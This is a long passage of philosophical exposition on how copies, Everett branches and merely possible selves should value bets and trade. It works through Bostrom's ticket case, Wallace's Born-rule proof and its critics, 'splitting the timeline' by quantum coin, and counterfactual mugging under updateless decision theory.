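A case of Bostrom's illustrates the theory. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person. On tails, it creates two, in identical rooms with no contact between them. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most each person should pay for the ticket?

Suppose everyone wants to maximise the total of all the money that people in their world end up with. Let *x* be the price. Everyone created is in the same position, so they all buy or all refuse. If they buy, one person loses *x* on heads, and two people each gain 1 − *x* on tails. The expected total is

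½(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − (3/2)*x*,

which is zero at a price of 2/3. If they care about the average instead, the gain on tails is not doubled:

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*.

The break-even price is now 1/2.

Nobody existed before the coin toss to commit these people to a price. Armstrong relies on the principle that a problem's origins don't matter, so he can treat the people as if they were copies of an earlier person who could commit. In the post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, the pseudonymous writer Beluga (2014) reaches the same prices by imagining that the machine is benevolent and gives people whatever price best serves their shared goal.

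On Armstrong's account, the buyers agree about the coin and will pay different prices because they differ in what they value. Their beliefs therefore can't be inferred from the two prices, even though these match the thirder's and the halfer's probabilities for tails. He thinks some of the long argument about Sleeping Beauty comes from leaving her attitude to her other selves unstated.

The average price also depends on who is included in the average. If *N* other people exist whatever happens, and the buyers care about them too, the break-even price becomes 2(1 + *N*)/(4 + 3*N*):

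| Other people in the average | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.664 |

With enough bystanders, someone who cares about the average pays almost as much as someone who cares about the total, because the buyers hardly change the size of the population and doubling the number of winners therefore almost doubles the gain.

Caring about the average can even make someone bet as if they thought extinction more likely than they do. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of surviving, and that 100 people will ever live if it does, but only 10 if it doesn't. One ticket pays $1 if humanity survives, and another pays $1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The first adds $1 to a population of 100 half the time, so it raises the expected average by $0.005. The second is just as likely to pay, but there is an even chance that the population is only 10 when it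 does, so it raises the expected average by $0.0275. Someone who cares about the average therefore prefers the second ticket, even if they think survival and heads are equally likely.

### Copies that are not quite alike

Linkings can also connect agents who differ slightly. Armstrong imagines that the people in the ticket case want only to raise money for a shared cause, with one exception. Each has an independent even chance of valuing a ticket at 0.05 more than its face value, perhaps because they like its colour. Both kinds of people would want to buy as a group at any price below 2/3, and neither would at any price above 2/3 + 0.05, so at these prices they can safely believe that they will decide alike.

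Between these two prices, agents who relied on the belief that they decide alike would make it false, because those who liked the colour would buy and those who didn't would refuse. If the agents drop the belief, neither kind buys, so they decide alike only as long as they don't rely on doing so.

For agents who differ more than this, Armstrong says the theory is incomplete until it includes an agreed way to divide the gains. Exact copies don't have this problem if they all follow the same strategy, because none of them can expect to do better than another. Once agents differ, there may be several ways to link their decisions that favour different agents, and choosing among them is a bargaining problem.

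### What a selfish copy should pay

Suppose each person in the ticket case cares only about their own money. Nobody's purchase affects anyone else, so these selves have nothing to trade or coordinate. Beluga and Armstrong still disagreed about the right price.

Armstrong at first argued for 1/2. If everyone who exists is given a dollar, that is worth 1 both to a selfish person and to someone who cares about the average, but on tails it is worth 2 to someone who cares about the total. Selfish people therefore seemed to have the same preferences as people who care about the average.

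Beluga argued for 2/3 with a thought experiment in which each of the two rooms already contains a gnome, who will advise whoever appears there. On tails, both rooms get a person, while on heads only one does, and the gnomes don't know which. By the ordinary rules of evidence, a gnome who sees a person appear should think tails twice as likely as heads, and so should advise a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. The person should follow this advice, because the gnome wants the same thing and knows the same things.

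The gnomes give bad advice to people who aren't selfish. If a gnome who sees a person counts the winnings in both rooms on tails, it values buying at (1/3)(−*x*) + (2/3) · 2(1 − *x*), and recommends paying up to 4/5. A commenter called lackofcheese traced this to the gnome in the empty room. If the gnomes care about the total even when their own room is empty, they must include the case where the only person is in the other room and loses *x*. Their calculation beforehand is then

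¼(−*x*) + ¼(−*x*) + ½ · 2(1 − *x*),

which gives 2/3 again. The 4/5 comes from ignoring the empty room, just as the deciders who say yea ignore the cases where they are not deciders.

A gnome who will serve a selfish person can ignore the empty room, because it has nobody's money to care about there. Its calculation is

¼ · 0 + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

which also gives 2/3.

Armstrong replied by treating a selfish person as half an altruist, who wants the highest total, and half a hater, who wants to gain money and the other person to lose it. On tails, the two people's gains cancel out for the hater, who therefore gets nothing from the ticket and would never pay for it. Averaging the two gives ½(1 − (3/2)*x*) + ½(−½*x*) = ½ − *x*, so the price is 1/2. Beluga answered that this works only if the definition of hatred changes partway through. If hatred is defined so that the mixture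 is selfishness in every possible outcome, the hater is also glad when somebody else loses money on heads, and becomes indifferent to the price.

Beluga then gave what may be the best argument for 1/2, speaking for an imaginary egoist. If the coin had landed the other way, someone else might have been in this room. The egoist doesn't see why being in the same room would make that person "me", any more than being next door would. The egoist and that person never shared a past, as two successors of one person would have. The egoist therefore sees no reason to tie their interests to a particular room, and decides to pay no more than 1/2.

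### Two kinds of selfishness

By 2017, Armstrong had concluded that both prices can be right, because there are two ways to be selfish. He calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, each has an even chance of being the only one created. This is how Sleeping Beauty would value buying a ticket at price *x*:

| | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
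|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists** | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| **Heads, only Snow White exists** | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| **Tails, both exist** | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| **Highest price** | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish person cares about one particular body and is indifferent to a world in which that body never exists, while a psychologically selfish person cares about whoever has their mind. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty would therefore count Snow White's losses even if only Snow White existed, because their minds are exactly alike. The two attitudes are indistinguishable in ordinary life, where nobody has duplicates.

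This explains the dispute well, but some ways of arriving at 1/2 remain hard to defend. In the discussion of Beluga's post, lackofcheese considers someone who averages over the people they might be in each world and ignores any world where they don't exist. This person will pay up to 1/2 while unsure which room they are in. If they learn that they are in the second room, they ignore the case where only the first is occupied and will pay up to 2/3. They would also pay up to 2/3 if they learned that they were in the first room, so their price rises whichever room it is. A psychologically selfish person, in Armstrong's sense, avoids this because they count the losses of whoever exists on heads, in either room.

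The choice between the two matters more when the numbers are large. Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" must bet on which of two theories of the universe is true. One implies that the universe contains a single copy of him, and the other that it contains a trillion trillion. If he cares about the total winnings of all his copies, he should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong finds this reasonable, since the philosopher would be betting on behalf of that many people. Armstrong thinks that a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, but by his own definitions this is true only of the psychologically selfish kind. A physically selfish philosopher would give the same odds as the altruist, even though he could win only a single payment. Beluga accepts that 2/3 seems to have this consequence, but doesn't regard it as a strong objection.

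Armstrong himself doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, because agents who could change their definition of it would often have reason to. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, describes what can go wrong. You are a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one in a billion chance of winning. You arrange for a computer to make a trillion copies of you if you win, run them for ten seconds so that they can enjoy the news, and then merge them back into one. If copies count equally when you ask what you are about to experience, the odds are a thousand to one in favor of seeing yourself win. Once the copies have merged, the odds are again a billion to one against your having won.

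Bostrom responded that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But someone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so these expectations break the usual rules for combining probabilities. One could instead deny that there is any fact about which future person will be you. Selfishness would then make no sense, and Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept that. He doubted that a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff, reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground.

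UDT doesn't have this difficulty, because an agent using it only has to judge how good each possible world would be, not what it should expect to experience. A world with a trillion briefly happy copies is worth whatever the agent thinks it is worth. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai says he can't simply adopt this approach because much of what people want concerns what they expect to feel, and he sees no obvious way to translate such wants into a ranking of worlds. He asks whether someone who faces torture in an hour should spend that hour making as many copies of themselves as possible, none of whom will be tortured, to make it less likely that they will be the one who suffers. That person would need to answer this question before they could use UDT to decide.

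## Selves in different Everett branches

If the Everett interpretation is right, any quantum measurement with more than one possible result makes copies of a person. These copies can never meet, exchange money or learn what the others did.

### Branches and their weights

Measuring an electron's spin gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a *superposition*, a combination of the two in which each has a number called its amplitude. Quantum states change according to a linear equation, so each part of a combination develops just as it would have alone. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) applies this to a detector that shows "up" for an up electron and "down" for a down one. If the electron is in a superposition, the detector must end in a combination of showing "up" and showing "down",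 and anyone who looks at it ends in a combination of seeing each result. The difference soon spreads to the surrounding air and light, a process physicists call *decoherence*, and from then on the two parts, called branches, hardly affect each other.

A branch's weight is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. When a branch splits again, the new weights add up to the old one. In standard quantum mechanics, these numbers are the probabilities of the two results. This is the *Born rule*, and experiments agree with it. On Everett's view both results occur, so it is unclear what the numbers could be probabilities of.

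Greaves (2003) explains in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* why we can't ignore the weights and count branches instead. Decoherence doesn't settle exactly where one branch ends and another begins. A slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can greatly change how many branches contain a given result while barely changing their total weight.

### How much to care about each successor

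Greaves argues that someone who is about to split, and knows the quantum state, has nothing to be uncertain about, because she will see "up" in one branch and "down" in the other. But she still needs to know how to balance the interests of the two people she will become. Greaves proposes that she should care about each in proportion to the weight of their branch, and calls the weights a *caring measure*.

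In her example, you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your spin-up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your spin-down successor gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. Say that chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the chocolate branch has a weight of 2/3, signing is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so you should sign. If its weight is 1/3, signing is worth −1/3, so you should not.

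The calculation is the same as for an ordinary gamble, but both people will exist, and one eats olives so that the other can have chocolate. Signing isn't a Pareto improvement, and the winner can't compensate the loser because nothing can pass between branches. The decision resembles Fernando's choice between charity and his children, where a weighted average could favour an option that left one self worse off.

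Greaves thinks we may have to accept as a basic principle that a branch's weight should determine how much we care about it, much as we accept that it makes sense to care about future people who are connected to us by memory and character. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch had made a stronger claim, arguing that any rational agent who believes in Everett's branches must treat their weights as probabilities.

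### Agreeing with one's descendants

*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) develops Deutsch's argument into a theorem. The theorem depends heavily on a requirement called *diachronic consistency*. Suppose you do something that splits you, and each of your successors will then choose between two acts. If every successor prefers the first act in their own branch, you must prefer that they all do the first act. Wallace says this rules out any conflict of interest between an agent and their future selves.

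He also assumes that a rational agent doesn't care about branching as such. If a measurement doesn't change anyone's reward, the agent is indifferent to whether it happens.

Game C gives a reward in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. Your successor with the reward could make another measurement that splits their branch into two branches of equal weight. They would be indifferent to doing so, since both branches keep the reward, and by diachronic consistency you must be indifferent too. With the extra measurement, C gives three branches of equal weight, two of which have the reward. If branches of equal weight are interchangeable, which Wallace proves separately, you should value C exactly as you value a game that splits you into three equal branches and rewards two of them. Similar arguments show that only total weights matter.

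Someone who valued a game by counting branches would break the rule. If one branch out of two had the reward, they would value the game at half the reward. If the rewarded successor then made a pointless measurement that split their branch in two, two branches out of three would have the reward, and the value would rise to two thirds of it. The original self would want the measurement made, but the successor who had to make it wouldn't care.

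Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that action takes time, and that nobody can carry out a plan if their later selves keep working against it. He illustrates this with a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke, which is to care about each successor in proportion to branch weight multiplied by body weight. Anyone who followed the rule would want their lucky successors to gain weight and their unlucky ones to lose it. The successors would not share this wish, so the original person would have reason to hire minders to enforce the diets.

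Wallace accepts that isolated conflicts between a person and their successors can be reasonable. Copying yourself and sending the copy on a dangerous errand might be callous, but it wouldn't be irrational, even if you had to stop the copy from shirking. He thinks Everettian branching is different because it happens constantly, so a rule that put people in conflict with their successors would do so all the time.

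Mandolesi objects that diachronic consistency contains a further assumption, which he calls *Branch Independence*. What you want for one branch must not depend on what is going on in the others. He describes three bets on spin measurements with equal weights:

| | Results | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | win $1,000 or lose $100 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| **B** | win $1,000 or get nothing | 1/2, 1/2 |
| **C**: B, then A for the successor who got nothing | win $1,000 or lose $100 | 3/4, 1/4 |

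Suppose you would rather take A than do nothing. The successor who got nothing from B will then want to take A, so diachronic consistency requires you to prefer C to B. But you might reason that B already guarantees that some of your successors will win $1,000, and that C only adds some who lose $100. To prefer C, you must think that more winning counts for more, even though you can't count the winners. Mandolesi says that until you have accepted the Born rule, nothing in Everett's theory obliges you to think this.

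This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a proof. It has less force against Greaves, who accepts from the start that weight matters. But it shows that diachronic consistency requires more than agreement between earlier and later selves. An agent and all their successors could agree perfectly while caring about how things go across all the branches together.

### Fair shares between branches

In an ordinary gamble, only one outcome will be real and we are unsure which, but if Everett is right, all of them are real. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, thinks a reasonable person might then have preferences about the whole collection of outcomes. Price compares such a person to someone who must decide how to treat a group of people.

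He imagines that a shark has bitten off his leg, and that a hospital offers to grow him a new one by copying his other leg. He is happy to accept a small risk of ending up with no legs. Then he finds out that the hospital copies the whole patient, takes a good leg from the copy, and leaves the copy legless in another ward. He is much less happy with this, even when told that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

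According to Price, we normally disregard an unlikely disaster because we are confident that nobody will suffer it. In Everett's universe somebody certainly will, and the low weight of their branch does not make their pain less real. He suggests that an Everettian might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of modest benefits to the rest. The same person might happily buy lottery tickets, since most of their successors would lose very little and one would certainly win the jackpot.

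In a panel discussion that Price reports, Greaves replied that dividing goods between different people is not like dividing them between one's own successors, because all of the successors are "me". Price answers that decision theory takes account of whatever the agent cares about when choosing, whether or not that includes the agent's own future.

Wallace instead answers that someone who worries about the worst-off successors can give bad outcomes a very low utility and still follow the Born rule. This accommodates much of what Price wants. It fails only if the agent refuses to accept a terrible outcome at any weight, however small. Wallace objects that nobody can control their actions finely enough to make that weight exactly zero.

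But one of Price's examples can't be handled by adjusting utilities. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second bequest leaves no child worse off, yet Price says many of us would think it worse because it is unjust. If we replace the children with seven successors in branches of equal weight, the second option has the higher weighted total for any utilities that increase with money.

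Price is right that a preference for equality isn't incoherent, but someone who chose equality here would turn down a Pareto improvement among their own successors. Six of the seven would be poorer, and the seventh would gain nothing and never learn what the others had. Parents may have good reasons to avoid favouritism, since children compare what they get and can feel slighted, but those reasons don't apply to people who can't interact.

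### An egalitarian and the grandchildren

*Has the Born rule been proven?* (Finkelstein, 2009) describes an agent called the Egalitarian, who wants all of their descendants to do equally well. The Egalitarian prefers a game that pays $2 in one branch and $3 in the other to a game that pays $1 and $4, although the branches have equal weight and both games pay $2.50 on average.

This preference alone is compatible with the Born rule, since anyone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last will share it. If *x* dollars are worth √*x*, the first game is worth 1.57 and the second 1.50. Finkelstein rules out this explanation by stipulating that each dollar is worth the same to the Egalitarian, who dislikes inequality between branches in itself.

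The conflict appears a generation later. Call the Egalitarian's two immediate descendants D1 and D2, and suppose each has a descendant of their own. The Egalitarian wants these two "grandchildren" to do equally well. D1 and D2 are also egalitarians, but each cares only about their own line. Suppose D2's descendant is going to get $3, and D1 can choose either $3 or $4 for theirs. D1 will choose $4. If the Egalitarian would give up a dollar for equality, they will wish D1 had chosen $3.

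Finkelstein asks whether this is irrational, and responds that people who follow the Born rule also have a concern that their descendants don't share. They care about the weights of the branches they are about to create, but once they are in a branch, its weight no longer matters to them, and they probably don't know what it is.

The retort is right that a Born-rule agent has a concern its descendants lack, but this concern doesn't make the agent disagree with them about any choice they face. Suppose D1 values its two options at 3 and 4, and its branch has weight *w*. The agent values them at 3*w* and 4*w*, plus the same amount for D2's branch in either case, so it ranks them as D1 does. The Egalitarian also compares D1's options with what D2's line is getting, which can reverse the ranking.

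Finkelstein has a better point about how much such conflicts matter. Wallace says that people branch trillions of times a second, but they don't make decisions that often. Occasional disagreements with their descendants needn't stop them from acting. Someone with quasi-hyperbolic discounting disagrees with their later selves about every task and every savings decision, but still gets things done by planning around those selves. The Egalitarian could do the same, for example by arranging beforehand that D1 will have only $3 to choose. Like Laibson's savers, the Egalitarian can bind a later self but can't collect payment from it.

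### Tossing a quantum coin

People torn between two aims sometimes propose to let a quantum measurement decide, so that their selves in some branches pursue one aim and their selves in the rest pursue the other. They may be unsure which moral view is right, or they may just like variety. Whether dividing their selves this way achieves anything depends on how they value what happens in different branches.

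Suppose that there are two goods, *P* and *S*, and that each branch can make 100 units in any combination. One can make only *P* everywhere, toss a quantum coin with equal weights and make only *P* or only *S* depending on the result, or make 50 units of each in every branch. Here are three ways of valuing the results:

| | Only *P* | Quantum coin | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***P* + *S*** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
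| **√*P* + √*S*, using weighted totals over all branches** | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| **√*P* + √*S* in each branch, then averaged by weight** | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |

If value is linear in weight, tossing the coin gains nothing, and it loses value if one good is even slightly better. If a unit of *P* is worth 0.51 and a unit of *S* is worth 0.49, making only *P* is worth 51 and tossing the coin is worth 50.

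The middle row is for someone who wants some of each good to exist but doesn't mind in which branches. With the coin, branches with half the total weight contain 100 units of *P*, and the rest contain 100 units of *S*. The weighted total is 50 units of each good, and √50 + √50 is about 14.1. Making 50 units of each in every branch gives the same totals, so the coin has no advantage over an ordinary mixture.

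In the bottom row, value is concave (each extra unit adds less than the one before) within each branch. Using the coin then gives everyone 100 units of a single good, worth 10, when they could have had a mixture worth 14.1.

The coin is therefore better than both alternatives only if the choice is indivisible, so that nobody can mix the two goods within a branch, and value is concave across branches. A career might be indivisible in this way. Even then, the best coin may be biased. If value were 2√*P* + √*S*, giving *P* four fifths of the weight would be worth 22.4, compared with 21.2 for equal weights and 20 for *P* alone.

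An agent who satisfies Wallace's axioms never values results as in the middle row. Such an agent values a gamble at the weighted average of what its branches are worth, so, like anyone with perfect recall, they gain nothing by randomising. The absentminded driver needed chance because he couldn't tell the junctions apart, whereas someone in the middle row wants different results for their own sake.

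### Would the historian stay a historian?

In a seminar, Adam Elga suggested a case like the one in the middle row. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace warns he may no longer endorse, describes someone who could become a physicist or a musician. They would slightly prefer physics, but would rather be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others than a physicist in all of them. In the 2009 version, a student must choose between physics and history.

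Wallace makes two replies. The first is that we may have described the options too crudely. If you have one square of chocolate and two friends, Alice and Bob, you might prefer to toss a coin even though you would pick Alice if you had to choose. You value one of them getting the chocolate through a fair process, and in ordinary decision theory this can be part of the outcome. Similarly, the student may find history more attractive if it results from a coin toss.

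His other reply is that if the process makes no difference to the student, the successor who ends up with history will switch to physics, because they prefer it and switching doesn't harm their counterpart.

That is true if each successor cares only about their own branch, but not if they still want there to be both a physicist and a historian. If the historian switched, there would be physicists in every branch, and the value in the middle row would drop from 14.1 to 10. A historian who still valued having both would not switch, as the original student wanted, so the two selves have no conflict of interest. They violate Wallace's axioms only because he requires an agent's preferences to depend on the state of the agent's own branch, the assumption Mandolesi questioned.

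Few people are likely to feel so strongly about careers in branches they will never see. Wallace found it hard to produce convincing examples, though he mentions one from a discussion in Oxford, in which someone must choose which of two new civilisations to start on an empty planet. We can at least imagine that person wanting both to exist somewhere.

When the coin does help, the gain comes from coordination. The successors all rank the possible results the same way, but they start out identical, so the only difficulty is getting them to do different things. The coin distinguishes them, as painted numbers distinguished the two taxis. It works better than having each taxi toss its own coin, because both results are certain to occur with the intended weights.

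The coin must produce different results in different branches. An unknown digit of pi would not work, because it is the same in every branch, so all the successors would make the same good. An ordinary coin may work if small quantum effects on the air, or in the thrower's muscles, can change how it lands.

The best choice also depends on what the other branches already contain. Suppose that your choice affects only 1 per cent of the total weight, and that the remaining 99 per cent contains an average of 80 units of *P* and 20 of *S* per branch. The total value is 13.46 if you make only *S* in your share, 13.43 if you toss the coin, and 13.41 if you make only *P*. Your contribution has almost no effect on how scarce either good is, so the best choice is to make whichever is scarcer. Even a person with concave values across branches will therefore seldom need the coin, unless their decision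 affects a large part of everything they care about.

### Splitting the timeline

Splitting the timeline is a proposal to apply the quantum coin to human extinction. People would make some important decisions by quantum measurement, such as whether a large foundation should invest in a particular AI company. If different branches follow different policies, they are less likely to meet the same fate. When two branches each have an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will. The proposal isn't presented as making extinction less likely from the point of view of someone inside a branch.

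In the simplest case, there are two policies, one of which saves humanity while the other destroys it, and nobody has any idea which is which. Ignoring all other branching, these are the prospects:

| | One policy everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that humanity survives somewhere** | 50% | 100% |
| **Chance that humanity dies out somewhere** | 50% | 100% |
| **Expected share of the weight that survives** | 50% | 50% |

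The coin guarantees that half the weight survives, whereas choosing one policy everywhere gives an even chance that all of it or none of it does. The coin is better if value is concave across branches. For example, if a surviving share *x* is worth √*x*, the coin is worth about 0.71, and choosing one policy everywhere has an expected worth of 0.5. If value is linear in weight, the two options are equally good. Someone who cared most about preventing extinction in any branch would avoid the coin.

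Choosing between the policies with a fair coin also lowers the expected share of branches that survive whenever there is some evidence about which policy is safer. If one policy has a 60 per cent chance of being the safe one, choosing it in every branch gives an expected surviving share of 60 per cent, while the coin gives 50 per cent.

Critics of the proposal pointed out that there are so many branches that some will almost certainly survive anyway. Quantum effects already influence many things, including which genes people inherit, so histories diverge on their own. The proposal's author agreed that this made the idea less exciting, but suspected that a deliberate split would still have some use, because some catastrophes are so hard to avoid that only very strange quantum accidents would prevent them.

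The criticism is decisive against anyone who cares only that humanity survives in at least one branch. Such a person resembles another of Finkelstein's characters, the Optimist, who judges every game by its best result, however small the weight of the branch where it occurs. An Optimist who is sure that humanity will survive in some branch has nothing more to gain. The criticism is weaker against someone with concave values, because survival in a branch with a weight of one in a million is worth only 0.001 on the square-root scale. But if histories already vary enough for humanity to survive in a steady share of the weight, one more coin toss will hardly change that share, so the concavity matters little.

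Splitting the timeline isn't a trade either, because the people in the doomed branches don't agree to die so that others can live, and they receive nothing in return. Everyone wants humanity to survive, and the coin is a hedge that a single planner who valued survival in this way would choose.

### Universes that specialise

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, argues that each universe should produce the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. The argument applies to both Everett branches and universes with quite different physics, some of which may be far better than ours at producing whatever we value. Their inhabitants can't send us anything, but an advanced civilisation could simulate other universes to work out what people there want, and make it for them if those people would do the same in return.

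A reader objected that he couldn't see how he would benefit from goods that stay in another universe. Stein-Perlman accepted that the case depends on people caring about what exists elsewhere. The following example shows what this requires. In two branches of equal weight, one self values only *P* and the other only *S*:

| | Could make this much *P* | Or this much *S* |
|---|---|---|
| **Self who values *P*** | 100 | 200 |
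| **Self who values *S*** | 200 | 100 |

By default, each self makes what it values, and the weighted totals are 50 units of *P* and 50 of *S*. If each instead makes what the other values, both totals double to 100, which is a gain from trade. If each cared only about its own branch, this swap would leave both with nothing they value. If both wanted to maximize the combined total of the two goods, each would make its 200 units without any deal.

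The terms of a trade between branches depend on the branches' weights. Suppose that the *P*-lover's branch has weight 0.9 and the *S*-lover's has 0.1. The default totals are now 90 units of *P* and 10 of *S*. A full swap would give 20 of *P* and 180 of *S*, which the *P*-lover would refuse. But if the *P*-lover spent a tenth of its effort on *S*, and the *S*-lover made only *P*, the totals would be 101 of *P* and 18 of *S*, and both would be better off. The self in the heavier branch has to do much less for the other because each unit it makes counts nine times as much.

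The successors of one person are unlikely to have such opportunities soon after they split. They begin with the same values, so they are close to the case in which Treutlein found that no trade is possible. Years later, a physicist and a historian who were once the same student may want different things, and each may be better placed to help the other's causes than their own. But by then each has less reason to think that the other will reason the same way.

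Stein-Perlman also doubts that "trade" is quite the right word. If everyone's values turned out to agree, there would be nothing to exchange. If they differed, everyone might do something more like adopting and maximising one compromise utility function than trading in a market. Self-interest could still lead the *P*-lover and the *S*-lover to accept such a function, since both do better under it than by default. But after that, each would only have to work out what its own branch could best contribute to the total.

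## Bargains with selves that might have existed

The *P*-lover and the *S*-lover live in different branches, but both exist. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a self who can help only someone who never came to exist. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100 and gives nothing in return. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You first hear about this after the coin has landed tails.

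| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You would pay** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **You would refuse** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. A UDT agent pays, because it compares policies using the probabilities it had before the toss. Nesov stipulates that you will never meet the predictor again, and that the coin lands tails in nearly all Everett branches, so you can't be paying to benefit a rich counterpart in another branch.

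As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, setting evidence aside in this way makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, because neither copy observes anything before choosing.

### Insurance between two possible selves

One can think of the $100 as an insurance premium. People insure their houses before they know whether there will be a fire, and most never get anything back. Here the tails self pays and the heads self would have collected, but payment is due only after the outcome is known. A commenter on Nesov's post compares this to a friend who buys you a $100 lottery ticket while you are out, when only two tickets are left and one of them wins $10,000. The ticket loses, and the friend asks for the $100. Another commenter agrees that you owe it. Others point out that you have a friendship to protect, and that the friend might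 have given you the winnings whether or not you would have covered a loss.

Real insurance makes good and bad outcomes more alike, whereas Nesov's deal pushes them further apart. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that is closer to insurance. Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs give him a reason to answer honestly, and he is good at working out how Alice plays.

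| | Alice's loss with a low card | Alice's loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She shows low cards** | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| **She never shows a card** | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice draws a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high. Hiding a low card loses her 25 cents, but being someone who hides it means she would have lost 75 cents less with a high one. This fully insures her, because she loses the same amount whichever card she draws, and it requires only that Bob understand her.

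If both possible selves care about the expected total, paying the $100 is a coordination gain. If each cares only about its own money, they have no gain from trade, because the tails self loses $100 and gets nothing. They would have one if the predictor made the same offer in both directions, asking for $100 however the coin landed and paying $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. If both paid, each would be $9,900 better off than if both refused. An EDT agent that cares only about its actual self could then have a reason to pay, which it lacks in Nesov's one-sided version, provided it took its own choice as strong evidence of what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

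### After the coin has landed

Someone who refuses to pay can admit that refusing would have cost them $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. They don't see why that matters, since it landed tails. They made no promise to the predictor, and paying now won't make them more likely to receive the $10,000.

The usual reply is to judge ways of deciding instead of single payments. A commenter on Nesov's post asks you to imagine that the coin landed heads and the predictor explained that you were getting nothing because you would have refused to pay. The commenter says you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that to be that sort of person you had better pay when asked.

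This reply shows that it would have been good to be committed, but someone who refuses can accept that. DiGiovanni's answer to the bets against Sleeping Beauty, that you can still refuse if nobody bound you, applies here too. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had likewise argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and argues for rejecting it. If he is right, the $4,950 counts against CDT and EDT even when the agent had no chance to commit.

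The sophisticated chooser from the coffee break also refuses to pay, which is consistent because they never planned to. Sylvester Kollin makes this point in the discussion of Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Wei Dai replies that a sophisticated chooser who could rewrite themselves before the toss would become someone who pays. Kollin agrees that sophisticated choice may undermine itself in this way.

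*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such payments as cooperation with one's past self rather than as a matter for decision theory. Paying then resembles keeping a resolution, which again raises Thoma's question of what a later self owes an earlier one. The case for paying is weaker here than it was for the worker, because the worker had made a resolution and the earlier self in Nesov's case had never heard of the predictor.

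If the predictor works by simulating you, paying can be justified another way. On heads, it simulates you being asked for the money, so when you are asked, you might be the simulation, as in Cooper and colleagues' treatment of Newcomb's problem. Even a CDT agent would then pay if it cared about the person outside the simulation. But the argument works by making you unsure how the coin landed, so it gives someone who is certain it landed tails no reason to pay.

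### Which earlier self?

UDT doesn't always recommend paying. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original predictor. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and the original otherwise. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and one of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. A UDT agent keeps using this *p* even after it has met the original predictor and knows that No-mega isn't coming.

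The choice of prior, meaning the probabilities an agent holds before seeing any evidence, therefore matters a great deal. Such theories recommend knowingly accepting less, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, doesn't consider this a decisive objection. He is more troubled by how unclear it is which epistemic position to judge policies from, and which policy that position would favour.

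*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates the worry with a predictor who returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A UDT agent who pays once will keep paying forever, since the calculation is the same each week. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. They may feel worse if the predictor used a digit of pi instead of a coin, because then the other result was never possible.

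His other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for refusing such deals. Suppose your prior gave even odds to living there or on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, then under UDT you should refuse the predictor on Earth, however sure you become that you are on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn which world they are in, but a broad prior will contain many worlds like Lizard World. Demski argues that a reason that comes from the prior deserves no more trust than the prior itself.

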